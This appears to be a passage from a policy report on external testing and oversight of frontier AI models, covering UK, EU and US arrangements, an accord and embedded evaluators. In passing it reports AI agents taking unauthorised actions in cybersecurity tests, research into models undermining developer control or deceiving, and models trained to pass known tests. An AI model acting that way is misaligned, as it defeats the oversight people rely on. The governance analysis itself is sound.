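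Early advice should therefore work best when someone can credibly refuse to approve the system. Gronow's interviews about environmental assessment are consistent with this. They suggested that developers respond more to being forced to act than to the information in the reports.

### Advice and approval for medicines

Medicines offer a partial test, because companies in the European Union need authorisation before they can sell a new one. During development, companies can ask regulators what evidence they will need. *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains that this advice matters most before clinical trials begin, particularly where official guidelines are missing or out of date.

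Between 2004 and 2007, 188 applications to the European Medicines Agency reached an outcome. The agency's committee approved 137, and the other 51 were refused or withdrawn. Researchers checked which companies had received advice on three features of their main trials: the primary endpoint (the main result a trial measures), the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. They then judged whether each company had followed the advice. The approval counts below are calculated from the odds ratios they reported.

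| Advice on the main trials | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received and followed | 39 | 38 | 97% |
| Received but not followed | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| None | 129 | 93 | 72% |

Getting advice made no measurable difference by itself, but companies that followed it did far better than those that ignored it. Companies that followed advice had about 15 times the odds of approval of companies that had none, though the plausible range runs from 2 to 111 because only one application that followed advice failed.

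About two-thirds of the companies followed advice that they were free to ignore, which fits the prediction. Companies also sought advice more often, and the share of applications with advice rose from 22 percent in 2004 to 47 percent in 2007. However, every company faced possible refusal, so a proper test would need to compare them with companies that received similar advice but did not need approval.

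The figures also don't prove that following the advice caused the approvals. Large companies followed it in 84 percent of cases, medium-sized ones in 60 percent and small ones in 25 percent, and larger companies were more likely to win approval anyway. Size can't fully explain the link, because both size and following the advice still predicted approval when the researchers considered them together. But the quality of the medicine might explain both why companies followed the advice and why they won approval. A company with a promising drug can safely run the demanding trial that regulators want, while one with doubts may choose an easier measure of success.

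New medicines fail to win approval in Europe mainly because of disappointing results on effectiveness and safety, and better advice about a trial can't make a drug work. The researchers also judged compliance in retrospect, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments. The figures leave out companies that gave up before applying, after hearing the regulators' requirements, and discouraging such applications may be one of the most useful effects of advice.

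The advice was about how companies tested their medicines, not which medicines they developed. A similar system for AI might greatly improve companies' safety tests but change few models, except where better tests exposed a fault early enough to fix it.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The UK AI Security Institute could give AI companies early advice but could not block a launch. This arrangement proved fragile when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved partners only, on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that comparable American organisations did get access and that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

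The American government's policy is a better explanation than retaliation by Anthropic. As Ticong notes, the institute had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. The report embarrassed Anthropic, but there is no evidence that the company was retaliating.

The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from the institute came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the policy had been for the US to review every new frontier model first. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access to Mythos 5.1. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, also in early September, but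 this could fit the policy if American officials had tested the model first.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October report in the Telegraph that the Trump administration had reversed its request. British testers had lost and perhaps regained their access within six weeks, neither time because of a British decision. Their access depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies.

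Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the exclusion by calling for mandatory testing and wrote that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute has more overall capacity than the American one. If so, even a thorough American test might not fully replace a British one.

### European powers over general-purpose models

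The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest possible fine would be €1.5 billion. If a repair cost €12 million, the company would have a financial reason to make it even if it saw only a 1 percent chance of that fine. Most fines would probably be much smaller, so the company would need to think the Commission more likely to act to have the same incentive.

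A company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. But the act requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing a computing power threshold or learning that they will cross it. Officials may therefore hear about a model while the company is still training it, when their advice, backed by the possibility of a recall, could affect the remaining stages.

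The act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This makes it a weak basis for acting against harm during a company's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, even if the company must later show that the finished model complies.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice deals with outside testing more directly, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Such access can follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. They suggest that testers might need only minimal information and the ability to query the model for a minor update, but should have full access to the model's internals when the decision to release it depends on their results.

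Vague rules weaken the anticipation effect, because developers can't tell which level of access officials will expect. A cautious company might offer more access than necessary, while a company in a hurry could offer the minimum and argue that it had complied.

### American export controls and access decisions

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model after release. It imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and related ITPro coverage, the government was worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic called a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

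The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. Outside pressure very probably caused these changes, because the company had publicly played down the fault and was losing customers while the restrictions lasted. There is no sign that Anthropic had to retrain the model.

The promise of early access may matter more in the long run. Officials had the power to stop one finished model, and they used it to get an earlier look at later models, which could lead to earlier advice on them.

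The administration also began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, although a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. A company that has seen a rival's models cut off may treat such a request much like an order.

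Anthropic may have been anticipating a refusal in this way when it released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, though the model's usefulness for sensitive biology and cybersecurity work was another reason to restrict it. If anticipation did play a part, the threat of a refusal made Anthropic adapt to the US government's concerns, and British safety testers lost access as a result. The power to stop or delay a system gives developers a reason to satisfy whoever holds that power, which may not help others with a stake in the system.

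### The White House Accord

The next American measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

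The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to several, listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- by 31 December 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls;
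- by the same date, each will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Under these dates, auditors could start work up to a month before the standards are due, when a company could still easily change a draft that an auditor found too weak. But nothing requires companies to consult their auditors about the standards, and an auditor who waited for the final version would be checking the company against rules it had written for itself.

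The accord also sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor in December, release several models the following spring and receive the first findings in the summer. The audit would have met every deadline but come too late to affect any of those models. The accord would have more force if companies expected it to become law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

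### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators have agreed to contracts that give them access to a company much earlier than a final audit would. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access so that it could examine training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised similar access.

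Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) builds on Marius Hobbhahn's argument that outside checks at release come too late. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and an outsider can't learn that by questioning the model. Apollo sells or hopes to supply this kind of evaluation, but both points are hard to dispute.

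The published arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | Length | What the evaluator can examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Alignment during training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Public reports, which can explain the limits on Apollo's work |
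| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training | Findings for the company and the public |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to see information it could not safely publish and then share their conclusions. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its announcement describes employee-like access only for METR.

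Apollo also has a team of six, at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plans to study whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control of them or their successors, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Answering the first question could lead to changes in training while it is still under way. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a later and narrower task, judging how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. Its findings are more likely to improve the next round of tests than to change the model already being tested.

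OpenAI also chose METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four groups work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under shared rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and the disclosure of findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators and noted that nobody had forced it to invite them. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord, which shows how a company can find it convenient to meet a weaker commitment instead of a stronger one.

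Publication is the main leverage these evaluators have. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. However, METR wrote in an early report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that although it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers.

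METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and how much its findings depended on that material. This right is valuable because readers would otherwise have assumed they were seeing the whole case. But other experts can't check METR's conclusions without the evidence, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company could also answer public criticism by disputing METR's interpretation of documents that nobody else can read.

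None of these evaluators has an announced power to block a launch. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors can rely on a regulator's legal powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. That is a fair description of METR's formal position, but expelling evaluators it had publicly invited would hurt the company, especially just after they had reported something alarming. In the terms of the model, embedded evaluators raise the chance that a fault becomes public, but the company still decides what to do about it.

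### The case against stronger gates

Companies object most often to delay. A draft of President Trump's 2026 order on AI would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. Trump postponed signing it after the industry complained, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Ninety days is a long time when leading companies release new models every few months. A delay can also harm the public, for instance when the people who fix security flaws have to wait for a model that finds them.

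Giving reviewers access during training can reduce that delay, even with a strict gate, because their review can overlap with the company's own work. A review that starts with the finished model adds its full length to the schedule. The shorter period, thirty days, is a little longer than the four weeks in the EU's Code of Practice, so it could still be long enough for a useful test if reviewers had all of it.

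Capture is a more serious problem. The few people who can evaluate a leading AI model tend to know the people who built it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. If the same small group could approve or refuse launches, companies would have far more to gain from influencing it.

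A government regulator would solve some of these problems but might have aims unrelated to safety. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the US government increasingly treats America's lead in AI as a security asset. Officials with that view could use a safety review to reward friendly companies or delay foreign competitors. This would be harder if officials had to publish their criteria and reasons, and if companies could appeal.

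Strict gates also encourage developers to treat the criteria as a checklist. This is partly intended, because developers can prepare for a review only if they know what the reviewer wants. But a company that knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them. Reviewers could publish the kinds of harm they look for and keep the individual tests secret. Preparation would be harder still with several regulators, because their advice could conflict. Critics of Europe's medicines system complain that this sometimes happens there, and a developer facing American, British and European reviewers could have the same trouble.

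Perhaps the best argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages companies to be candid. Government testers saw Anthropic's list of known weaknesses but could not refuse a launch. If they could have, sharing the list might have been costly. For example, if sharing it raised the chance of refusal from 2 to 10 percent, and a refusal would cost $500 million, the company's expected loss would rise by $40 million. Its lawyers would probably then advise it to share only what the law required.

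Companies would be more willing to disclose problems if the penalty for hiding them were larger than the penalty for reporting them. Regulators could also have one team give confidential advice and another make the decision, but the first team would then have to stay silent about faults that the second might miss. The European committee that advises companies on medicines also judges their applications, yet the share of companies asking for advice more than doubled in three years. Companies were evidently willing to discuss their plans with people who could later reject their applications, although nobody knows what they left out.
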